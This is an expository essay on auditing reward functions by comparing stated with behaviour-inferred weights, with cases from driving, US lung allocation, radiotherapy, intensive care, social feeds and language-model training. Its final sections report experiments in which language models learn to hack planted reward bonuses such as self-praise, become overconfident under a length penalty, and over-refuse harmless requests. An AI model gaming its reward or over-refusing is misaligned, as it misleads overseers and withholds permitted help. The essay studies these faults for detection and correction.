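A choice is informative only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

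The same error can make a correct driving reward look biased. Suppose riders and the designer's reward both put a weight of 0.6 on speed, but an app offers riders only policies A and C because no car running B is nearby. They choose A, which is worth 6.8 to them, over C, which is worth 4.8. An auditor who thinks B was available will infer a weight above 0.625 and report that the designer undervalues speed, when the choice only implies a weight above 0.47.

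Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava and a goal worth 2 points. They compared a robot that knew which routes the person had considered with one that assumed a different set, and measured how much reward the second robot lost because of its mistake.

| The robot's list of options | Who has the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
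| Adds options the person didn't have | Both | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Both | 0.00 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Only the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Only the robot's list | 2.06 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, because the robot usually ended up with the same best route. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was nearly 25 points. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's list, that route was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes and lava.

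Errors that left the best option on both lists did little harm on average. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few, since a long list is less likely to make the person's choice look like the worst one available. That advice does not hold for the peanut shopper, because the extra option misleads the robot. An auditor who controls the app can do better by recording which cars the app showed each rider, although this won't reveal which ones the rider noticed.

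### Correct inference from the wrong behaviour

An auditor could allow for impatience, false beliefs and missing options and still end up with the wrong standard. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* found that people wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. A better behavioural model would estimate the weights behind their driving more accurately, but the car needs the weights they have as passengers. The same doubt applies to using time spent on a website as a measure of what its users want.

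Most of the drivers preferred the style they believed was their own, so a driver's description of their style may be a better guide to the car they want than a recording of their driving. An auditor can check for this by inferring one set of weights from how people drive and another from the rides they choose as passengers. If the designer's weight differs only from the first set, the reward for a passenger car probably doesn't need changing.

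## Stated and inferred weights in medicine, organ allocation and social media

Psychologists were comparing people's stated weights with the weights implied by their decisions long before engineers wrote rewards for self-driving cars. They show an expert many cases, record the expert's judgment of each, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce those judgments. *Determinants of linear judgment*, an analysis of such studies, traces the statistical method to a series of papers from 1964 and gives the model as

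$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j}\,X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

Y is the expert's judgment, the X's are the facts of the case, the β's are the weights, and ε is the part of the judgment that the weights don't explain. The method was already called policy capturing when Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) reviewed the field in *Behavioral Decision Theory*.

Suppose a doctor rates how urgently patients need a bed and says that breathing trouble and age, each scored from 0 to 10, count equally. The doctor gives 6.8 to a patient with 8 for breathing and 2 for age, and 3.2 to a patient with 2 for breathing and 8 for age. Equal weights would give both patients a 5. The weights that fit the ratings are 0.8 for breathing and 0.2 for age, so breathing counts four times as much. But if older patients always had worse breathing, a regression couldn't separate the two weights.

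*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* compared the weights people stated with weights inferred by regression. Regression reproduced people's judgments most accurately, as expected, because it picks the weights that best fit the judgments it is given, but stated weights sometimes did nearly as well. When people described a policy in which each fact counted the same whatever the other facts were, their stated weights and the regression led to very similar predictions. The predictions were much less similar for people who said that one fact's importance depended on another. An auditor who finds a gap between stated and inferred weights should therefore check whether a weighted sum can express the expert's policy.

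### The weights implied by the US lung allocation rules

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Until 2023, its rules for lungs sorted candidates into 36 classes, mainly by distance. Everyone whose transplant hospital was within 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) of the donor came before everyone further away. Age and blood type divided each distance zone into classes, and a lung allocation score ranked most of the candidates within a class. The score ran from 0 to 100 and rose with the risk of dying without a transplant and with expected survival after one. A candidate with a score of 90 at a hospital 251 nautical miles away ranked below one with a score of 30 at a hospital 249 nautical miles away.

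These rules contained no figure for how many miles a point of medical need was worth. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, estimated one from the rankings the rules had produced. They used 6,466 ranked lists from 2018 for lungs from adult donors, with an average of 402 candidates on each list. Their method treats a list as a series of choices, in which the top candidate wins against everyone, the next wins against everyone who remains, and so on:

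$$P(\text{list}) = \prod_{k} \frac{\exp(V_k)}{\sum_{m \ge k} \exp(V_m)}$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula applied once for each place on the list. V is a candidate's priority, and the best fit for lungs from adult donors was

$$V = 0.040 \times \text{score} - 0.007 \times \text{distance} \pm 1.008 - 1.601 \times \text{child}$$

The 1.008 is added if the candidate's blood type is identical to the donor's and subtracted otherwise. "Child" is 1 for candidates under 12 and 0 otherwise. Being 143 nautical miles closer was equivalent to 25 points on the lung allocation score, or 5.7 nautical miles per point.

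Stewart and colleagues checked the formula on 2,359 lists. Its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the real ones, so about 90% of pairs were in the same order. On the worst list, tau was only 0.27. The rules rank a candidate with a score of 50 at 200 nautical miles above one with a score of 90 at 251 when both have the donor's blood type. The formula reverses that order, giving the nearer candidate 1.608 and the sicker one 2.851.

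A computer had applied the rules without error, so human mistakes explain none of these differences. The differences arise because a weighted sum can't reproduce a boundary. The old rules gave distance infinite weight between zones and no weight within them, and 5.7 is an average of the two. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the inferred weights may not be the ones policymakers intended.

### What people said the weights should be

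*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) describes how OPTN asked people to compare the importance of six goals in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method, known as the analytic hierarchy process, turns these answers into weights. For example, if someone considers urgency twice as important as blood type and four times as important as short journeys, their weights for the three are 57%, 29% and 14%.

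There were 196 participants, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. OPTN's lung committee did the exercise too. Alcorn compares both sets of answers with the weights inferred from the rules:

| | Old rules | Lung committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% |
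| Age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Distance or efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Blood type and other biology | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 9% | 11% |

(The committee's column adds up to only 91%. The 10% for biology may be a misprint for 19%, since biology ranks above survival in the committee's results.)

The old rules and the exercise differed on which ages to favour, but the row for age doesn't show this. For lungs from adult donors, the old rules ranked children under 12 below older candidates in the same zone, whereas participants in the exercise were asked how much priority to give everyone under 18. The percentages show only how much age counted, so 4% and 22% look like different amounts of the same preference.

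The 81% for distance is also misleading. Stewart and colleagues measured importance by the difference between the best and worst possible values of each factor. For distance, the worst value was 4,415 nautical miles, and Alcorn notes that transplanting lungs over such a distance may not be feasible. With the same coefficients, a shorter maximum distance gives very different percentages:

| Longest distance considered (nautical miles) | Distance | Lung allocation score |
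|---|---|---|
| 4,415 | 81% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 27% |
| 500 | 32% | 35% |

Alcorn reports that distance remained the most important factor over less extreme ranges, but the published coefficients support this only for ranges above about 550 nautical miles.

The gap is still very large without percentages. A meeting summary from OPTN (2020) gives the number of nautical miles that would offset each medical difference:

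| Medical difference | Old rules | Lung committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more point on the lung allocation score | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |
| One day less to live without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more to live after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

On this measure, the committee valued a point of medical priority at 43 times as many miles as the rules did. But the stated figures are also uncertain, because participants compared efficiency with other goals in the abstract, and a scale designed by the committee then converted their answers into miles. One committee member found the results unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Laboratory studies have found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes, and these participants had no range to adjust to.

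There were other reasons for caution. Many of the patients came from the Washington, D.C., area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part, according to another OPTN summary (2020). Some patients found the exercise stressful and felt they were playing God. OPTN's staff considered a survey with detailed scenarios but thought it would work less well with patients. When concerns were raised about the number of participants, staff replied that the exercise was not an opinion poll and that informed answers mattered more than a large sample.

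### How the committee handled the gap

The committee did not treat either set of weights as correct. According to Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, it used them to choose scenarios for a simulation of the transplant system. One early scenario put 40% of the weight on efficiency, to represent a system closer to the old rules, and two others put 6% on it. Six later scenarios gave it 10%, 15% or 20%, with urgency and survival after transplant weighted either equally or about 2 to 1. Some of the results were:

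| Efficiency | Urgency to survival | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 2 to 1 | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 10% | Equal | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 15% | Equal | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| 20% | Equal | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 10% | 2 to 1 | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 20% | 2 to 1 | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

The committee settled on 25% for urgency, 25% for survival, 15% for biology, 20% for being under 18, 5% for having donated an organ and 10% for efficiency. The weight on efficiency matches the community's answers. Slides from the committee's chair, in the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), give another reason for it: 10% led to the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions. The committee weighted urgency and survival equally, even though weighting urgency more heavily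 led to fewer deaths on the waiting list in the simulation.

Some of the final weights came from discussion. In an informal poll, ten of 15 committee members wanted to drop the priority for people who had donated an organ. One argued that donating a kidney has nothing to do with needing a lung. The committee kept the priority in the final policy after consulting the leaders of other organ committees about treating donors consistently. An auditor who compared the priority's 5% weight with the members' votes would find a mismatch, but it would reflect deliberate policy, not a mistake.

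### A later change to the weight on distance

The new system began in March 2023. In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order, which coincided with the new system. In response, OPTN's board voted in November 2025 to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025). The board aimed to shorten journeys and simplify the process so that hospitals would follow the list more often. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

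The board raised the weight by half and also changed how the system converts distance into points. Under the 2023 formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Under the 2026 formula, the difference is 9 points, about seven times as much. An auditor who compared only the two weights would miss most of the change.

The comments published with OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* show how much people still disagreed about the change in June 2026. Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington wrote that it would harm patients and had gone ahead without public comment. One commenter who had criticised the change later supported the higher weight, partly because it might reduce the incentive to keep candidates on the list until they are extremely ill. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent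 Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* says that OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change.

Neither the old rules nor the 2020 exercise could have shown how new weights would affect compliance. The evidence so far shows only that the rise coincided with the new system. If the system did cause the rise, the designers had left out an outcome that comparing weights would not have revealed.

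### Weights from accepted treatment plans

Radiotherapy planners face a similar trade-off, because radiation that reaches a tumour also reaches healthy organs. Planning software can combine the doses to each organ into a weighted sum and search for the plan with the smallest sum. Inverse optimization starts from a plan that doctors have accepted and searches for the weights that would make that plan the best, or nearly the best.

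*Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) cites a 2014 demonstration by Chan and colleagues in which inferred weights led to clinically acceptable cancer treatments. This is good evidence that the weights are usable, though other weights may also lead to acceptable treatments. Past practice is also the standard, so if doctors routinely accept too much radiation to one organ, the inferred weights will include that habit.

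Combining plans from different doctors can lead to much worse errors. Dong and Zeng describe a problem with two quantities to minimize. In radiotherapy, these could be the doses to two organs, measured relative to a reference plan at (0, 0). Half of the doctors choose plans around (−0.15, 0.9), which protect one organ at the expense of the other, and the other half choose plans around (0.9, −0.15), all of which are sensible compromises.

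An analyst who assumes that all the doctors have the same weights, and treats the differences as noise, will look for the single plan closest to all their choices. The average choice is (0.375, 0.375), which is worse than the reference plan for both organs. Only weights of zero on both doses can explain it. If the analyst rules out zero weights by requiring a plan on the edge of what is possible, the closest plan is (0.5, 0.5), and the weights that explain it imply that the doctors want as much radiation as possible in both organs.

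Every doctor in the example chose well, so better data on each choice would not help. Dong and Zeng's own method avoids the error by estimating how preferences vary across the group. Plotting the individual choices before fitting a model would help in an audit, because two separate clusters would be obvious in the plot.

### Differences between groups of patients

Past practice may also be unfair. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) inferred clinicians' priorities from the intensive-care records of a Boston hospital. They studied 4,488 patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. They sorted patients' conditions into 200 states for each illness and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how desirable clinicians considered each state, on a scale from −1 to 1.

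They then measured how far each patient's treatment fell short of the best available under the inferred reward. For each step, they compared the expected reward of the treatment given with that of the best treatment:

$$C = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{\,r_{\text{given}}(t)-r_{\text{best}}(t)}\Big)^{1/n}$$

If the treatment falls short by 0.1 at half the steps and is the best available at the others, the average shortfall is 0.05 and C is about 0.95. The main analysis excluded the half of patients with the lowest scores and estimated the reward again from the rest, on the theory that a patient who received a few clearly poor decisions had probably received others.

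In the low blood pressure group, the average shortfall was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026), and 0.0138 larger for single patients than for married ones. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had a larger shortfall than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. There were no significant differences in the sepsis group. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest this is because sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias. The paper's introduction places the racial difference in the sepsis group, but its results and discussion place it in the low blood pressure group.

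The racial difference is about half a percent of the reward's full range. The test for race was one of eight such tests, so a strict correction for multiple testing would make the difference non-significant. The difference by marital status would remain significant, but Bovenzi and colleagues note that age may explain part of the pattern.

These results show that some patients' treatment departed further from the usual pattern. The study fitted a single reward for each illness, so the results do not show that clinicians had different priorities for different groups. White patients made up 86% of the low blood pressure group, so the usual pattern there mostly reflects their care. A system trained on the inferred reward would treat that pattern as correct, and a fairer hand-written reward that departed from it would look biased.

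It is also unclear whether the usual pattern was good for patients. The patients whom the method removed were as likely to die in hospital as the others. In the final sepsis results, patients in the 25 states the method rated most desirable were breathing pure oxygen on average, which is a treatment for severe illness and surely not a goal in itself. The method may have rated these states highly because patients were often in them, or because of how the researchers filled in missing measurements.

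*Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct comparison. A program learns how clinicians treat one group of sepsis patients, predicts how they would have treated another group in the same condition, and compares the prediction with the treatment that group received. This could reveal unequal treatment without assuming that either group's care was ideal. But if clinicians acted on something missing from the records, a justified difference in treatment could look like bias.

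### Social media feeds

On social media, the system serves the same people who supply the behaviour, which removes one source of error but adds another. Platforms often rank posts by the reactions they expect them to get. Facebook's staff, for example, set the points for reactions by hand and later revised them.

Suppose a feed gives a post 1 point for each expected like and 5 for each expected comment. A friend's holiday photo with 40 expected likes and 2 expected comments gets 50 points, while a post that starts an argument, with 10 likes and 20 comments expected, gets 110. If users say they would rather see the photo, the score based on their behaviour ranks the two posts in the opposite order from their stated preference.

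This feed would probably pass an audit based on behaviour, because people do comment more on the argument. But the feed also influences the evidence by showing more arguments, which draw more replies and add more signs of interest to the record. Asking users what they want to see more of would at least give the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on counting every comment as approval.

Stated preferences can also be wrong, because people may describe the feed they think they should want, just as many drivers were wrong about their own driving style. An auditor could test both stated and inferred preferences by giving some users a feed based on their answers and asking them after a few weeks whether they are happier with it. If they are, the original feed probably put too much weight on comments.

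### Comparisons without a known right answer

Nobody knows the true weights for lung allocation, sepsis treatment or a social media feed, so a gap between two sets of weights doesn't by itself show which is wrong. It can still rule out some defences of a design. The old lung allocation score put 67% of its weight on urgency and 33% on survival after transplant. Every group in the 2020 exercise wanted more weight on survival, from 44% among hospital professionals to 64% among the general public, so no one could defend the old balance as a compromise between them.

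The lung committee's own answers went the other way, with about 75% of the weight on urgency. Part of the reason was that the question defined survival as living for one year after the transplant. The committee's chair considered that almost a given, while some other participants seem to have had longer survival in mind. Discussion revealed that some of the apparent disagreement about weights was a disagreement about what survival meant, which no regression on the answers would have detected. The committee later switched to a five-year measure.

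In the simulations, all six later scenarios reduced deaths on the waiting list by at least a third, so the case against the old rules did not require knowing the exact weight for distance. It still required accepting longer journeys and, in some scenarios, slightly more deaths after transplant. Choosing between weights of 10% and 15% was harder. The simulated trade-off was nine deaths on the waiting list against 70 nautical miles of median travel, and people who agreed on those figures could still disagree about the weight.

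## Audits of reward functions for language models

Engineers who train language models also choose weights by hand, but they usually combine them with a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then trains on those scores. The learned reward comes from human judgments, but designers make several choices around it that can introduce bias.

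### Hand-made choices in training

One of these choices is a length penalty. Reward models often score longer answers higher whether or not they are better, so designers subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study a penalty of this form:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, R_RM is the reward model's score and n(y) is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). With λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 100-token answer loses 8, so the longer answer wins only if the reward model scores it more than 8 points higher. λ is a scalarization weight, and whoever sets it decides how much more quality an answer needs to make up for 100 extra tokens.

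For open-ended tasks such as health advice, designers may write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a second language model judge each answer against it. A rubric might give 5 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and 1 point for a kind tone. The designers choose both the criteria and the points, so the rubric can reflect their biases. The judging model can add its own, for example by scoring flattering answers too highly.

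Designers also decide how far training may move the model from its starting point. The usual method penalises departures from the starting model π₀, and the best policy then gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This resembles the noisy-rationality formula, but it includes the starting model's probability for each answer, and β now measures the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their proportions, and two reward functions that rank all answers identically can produce different models.

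### Inferring a trained model's goal

An outside auditor may have access to a finished model but not to the reward used to train it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the reward by inverse reinforcement learning. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the same models before training, and fitted a reward function that scored the non-toxic output in each pair higher.

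The recovered rewards classified 500 test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training the smaller model with the recovered reward reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards reduced it only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%.

These figures are weak evidence that the method could uncover an unknown goal. Joselowitz and colleagues knew the goal was to avoid toxicity and chose the pairs accordingly, so the accuracy mainly shows that the method can learn to recognise toxic text. The recovered rewards even classified text slightly better than the original did, which would be useful in a toxicity filter but not in an audit, where the copy needs to include the original's faults. The fitting also produced a different reward after each of its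 60 rounds. Eight of these performed about equally well but differed in how heavily they penalised toxic text, an example of the familiar problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, don't need to name the goal in order to recover the reward. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train a network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. According to the formula for the best policy, the ideal score is

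$$\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a long answer 50% of the time and the trained model does so 80% of the time. Training multiplied the probability of a long answer by 1.6 and that of a short one by 0.4, so the inferred reward is higher for a long answer than for a short one by β log 4, or about 1.39β. If the starting model had already given long answers 80% of the time, the difference would be zero. The method detects what training changed, so it would miss a bad habit the starting model already had.

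The next step breaks the recovered reward into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature f_i has a fixed weight ω_i, so the reward becomes a sum that an auditor can read term by term:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i\, f_i(x,y) + c$$

Beigi and colleagues then take answers known to exploit the reward. They flag every feature whose contribution to the reward of these answers is more than two standard deviations above its average. Another language model describes what the texts activating each feature have in common.

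The method was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters and five existing reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two put 84% to 88% of pairs in the same order. Models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean no difference.

In a case of length bias, the method flagged 22 features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padded lists. In a model that refused too much, it flagged stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Penalising such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

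To get this far, the auditor needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the model exploiting its reward, so they must already suspect the fault. Feature descriptions can also mislead. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) similarly splits a reward model into features. One feature with a positive weight, labelled "Guidance and support", is active on a message ending "Take care!" and on a sentence about how to write a story of struggle against oppression. An auditor who read only the label would probably approve the feature without noticing that it may also reward pleasantries.

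Both of these methods infer the reward the model was trained on, so a perfect reconstruction of a biased reward would reproduce the bias. To detect that bias, the auditor still has to find out what people prefer and compare it with the inferred reward. The methods are most useful when the designer will not disclose the reward or when a large learned component makes it unreadable.

### Turning comparisons into principles

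The comparisons used to train reward models record people's choices but not their reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to summarise those choices as written principles. A language model looks at pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". A program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices and drops those that do poorly. The researchers evaluate the final list by having a language model use it to choose between answers and counting how often its choices match the originals.

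An auditor could compare such a list with a rubric. If raters consistently reward a confident tone and the rubric doesn't mention tone, the designer may have left out something people care about. Or the raters may have mistaken confidence for knowledge, in which case the designer was right to leave tone out. The comparison can reveal the disagreement but can't show which explanation is correct.

The choices a list predicts also depend on how the list is applied. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three collections of comparisons with six language models. Lists of principles reproduced 64.5% of the raters' choices, compared with 50% for guessing. When a majority vote among the principles decided each pair, the figure was 60.7%. The two ways of applying the same principles agreed on only 73% of pairs.

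Language models also differed in how they interpreted the principles. When two models considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% within a single model. Clifford and colleagues improved the lists by discarding weak principles early and rewriting marginal ones using examples where those principles had failed. Majority voting then did almost as well as a language model (64.6% against 65.5%), and the two agreed on 78% of pairs.

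A plain list of principles has no weights, which is its main weakness for auditing trade-offs. "Prefer accurate answers" and "prefer short answers" conflict whenever accuracy takes more words, and the language model that applies the list determines which takes priority. An auditor could use the list to find a criterion missing from a rubric, but not to show that a criterion worth 5 points should have been worth 3. Clifford and colleagues also tried decision trees, which state explicitly how the principles combine. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead starts with a preference model and expresses what the model has inferred in ordinary language that people can edit.

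### Rewards with a planted bias

A direct way to study a faulty reward is to plant the fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with two judges. One scored answers against a rubric, and the other added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}$$

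Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the reward score for each of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the biased score in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

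| Task | Planted bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

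Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. Training on the clean score raised these to 33.3 and 47.4, but training on four of the six biased rewards made the model worse.

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common among successful answers than unsuccessful ones in the first 60 steps. The model mostly exploited such features early, presumably because ordinary training was already making them more frequent. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that an auditor who checks only early outputs could miss a serious fault. Self-praise did the most damage in both tasks and took more than 450 steps to appear.

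The model never exploited two of the bonuses, those for blessings in the instruction task and for the format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them. If so, an error in a reward can be harmless in one training run and do considerable harm in a longer one.

A general benchmark could also have been misleading. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the instruction model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained on the clean score scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the exploited habits raise the ratings given by the benchmark's judge.

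They also built a program that looks for exploitation in training logs without access to the clean score or the bonus. It found all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained exploitation, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

Designers add bonuses of this kind by hand, so the results apply fairly directly to reward shaping. They are less informative about badly worded criteria or wrong weights within a rubric, which the experiment did not change. The clean score also came from a language model, so nobody checked the reward against human preferences.

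### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

If an auditor does find a bias, the obvious response is to correct it. Lamparth and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using the length penalty described earlier, with four runs at each of three strengths:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
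| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. The multiple-choice test showed no harm. Accuracy and confidence did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

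Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias in a reward redirects training towards another. They argue that hedging adds words and that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty increases the incentive to sound certain. They didn't test this explanation directly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but the fall in accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase. The size of that fall is uncertain, as the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small model and one reward model.

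The reward model had other exploitable faults. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit in which researchers rewrote answers without changing their length, then scored them with this reward model and with a stronger language model as judge. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that the judge disliked, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

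### What a fixed set of cases can't show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no auditor, even one who knows the true reward, can use a score on a fixed audit distribution to distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved elsewhere. In a simplified version of their proof, the reward gives one point per unit of length, confidence and accuracy, although only accuracy matters. The designer removes the length term.

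Rewarding length also promotes whatever tends to accompany length in the starting model's answers. If longer answers are usually more accurate, for example, the reward for length raises accuracy as a side effect, and removing it takes that benefit away. When β is 1, each feature has a variance of 1, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, the changes are

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = -\,\text{corr}(\text{length, accuracy}), \qquad \Delta\,\text{confidence} = -\,\text{corr}(\text{length, confidence})$$

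The table shows four starting models in which each correlation is 0.5, −0.5 or 0.

| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| More accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | The bias moves to confidence |
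| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same original reward, corrected reward, true reward and audit cases. Any score calculated from these is therefore also the same, whether it is the share of pairs ranked correctly, a distance between rewards or the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the rows differ only in the starting model, which isn't used to calculate these scores.

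The proof holds only if the audit cases differ from the starting model's outputs. If the cases are a sample of those outputs and β is known, the auditor can estimate the result of training by giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting model almost never gives.

The theorem shows that fixed cases can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with the quality of the result when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and at 0.61 when it was used to train a model. Fixed cases are a useful first filter, but an auditor shouldn't rely on them alone.

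### Testing the trained model's outputs

To see whether published corrections have this problem, Lamparth and colleagues retested two of them on five reward models. One subtracts the typical effect of length from each score. Across all answers to one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model used to pick the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one for that use, and its average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

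The other correction removes the direction that represents length from the reward model's internal activity. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the answers with four of them. Some of the same researchers had developed this correction, but the result at least suggests that a bias can be reduced without making the answers worse.

They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in learned preferences. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better results from the corrected models but gave too little detail about what else had changed. The remaining 13 gave too little evidence to tell success from failure. None of the 30 measured whether the corrected model had become more confident.

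An audit should also test the trained model's outputs. The auditor trains one model on the old reward and another on the corrected one, or samples many answers and picks the highest-scoring one under each reward. The auditor then measures how much true quality has changed and checks whether the correction has affected features it wasn't meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting model.

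They prove that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart if the list of irrelevant features is complete. In practice it won't be, so a pass only means that the bias hasn't moved to any listed feature. True quality is also harder to measure outside trivia, because there is no answer key. For health advice or essays, the auditor would have to ask people to compare the two models' answers, and those people's preferences could be wrong.

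### Hand-written rewards for other systems

The theorem covers any reward that is a single number, including a rubric score. It concerns corrections to an existing reward, not the quality of the first version. It also assumes that the system gives one answer at a time and is penalized for departing from its starting model. A car trained from scratch has no starting model, and each of its actions affects the situations it meets next, so the proof doesn't apply directly to driving.

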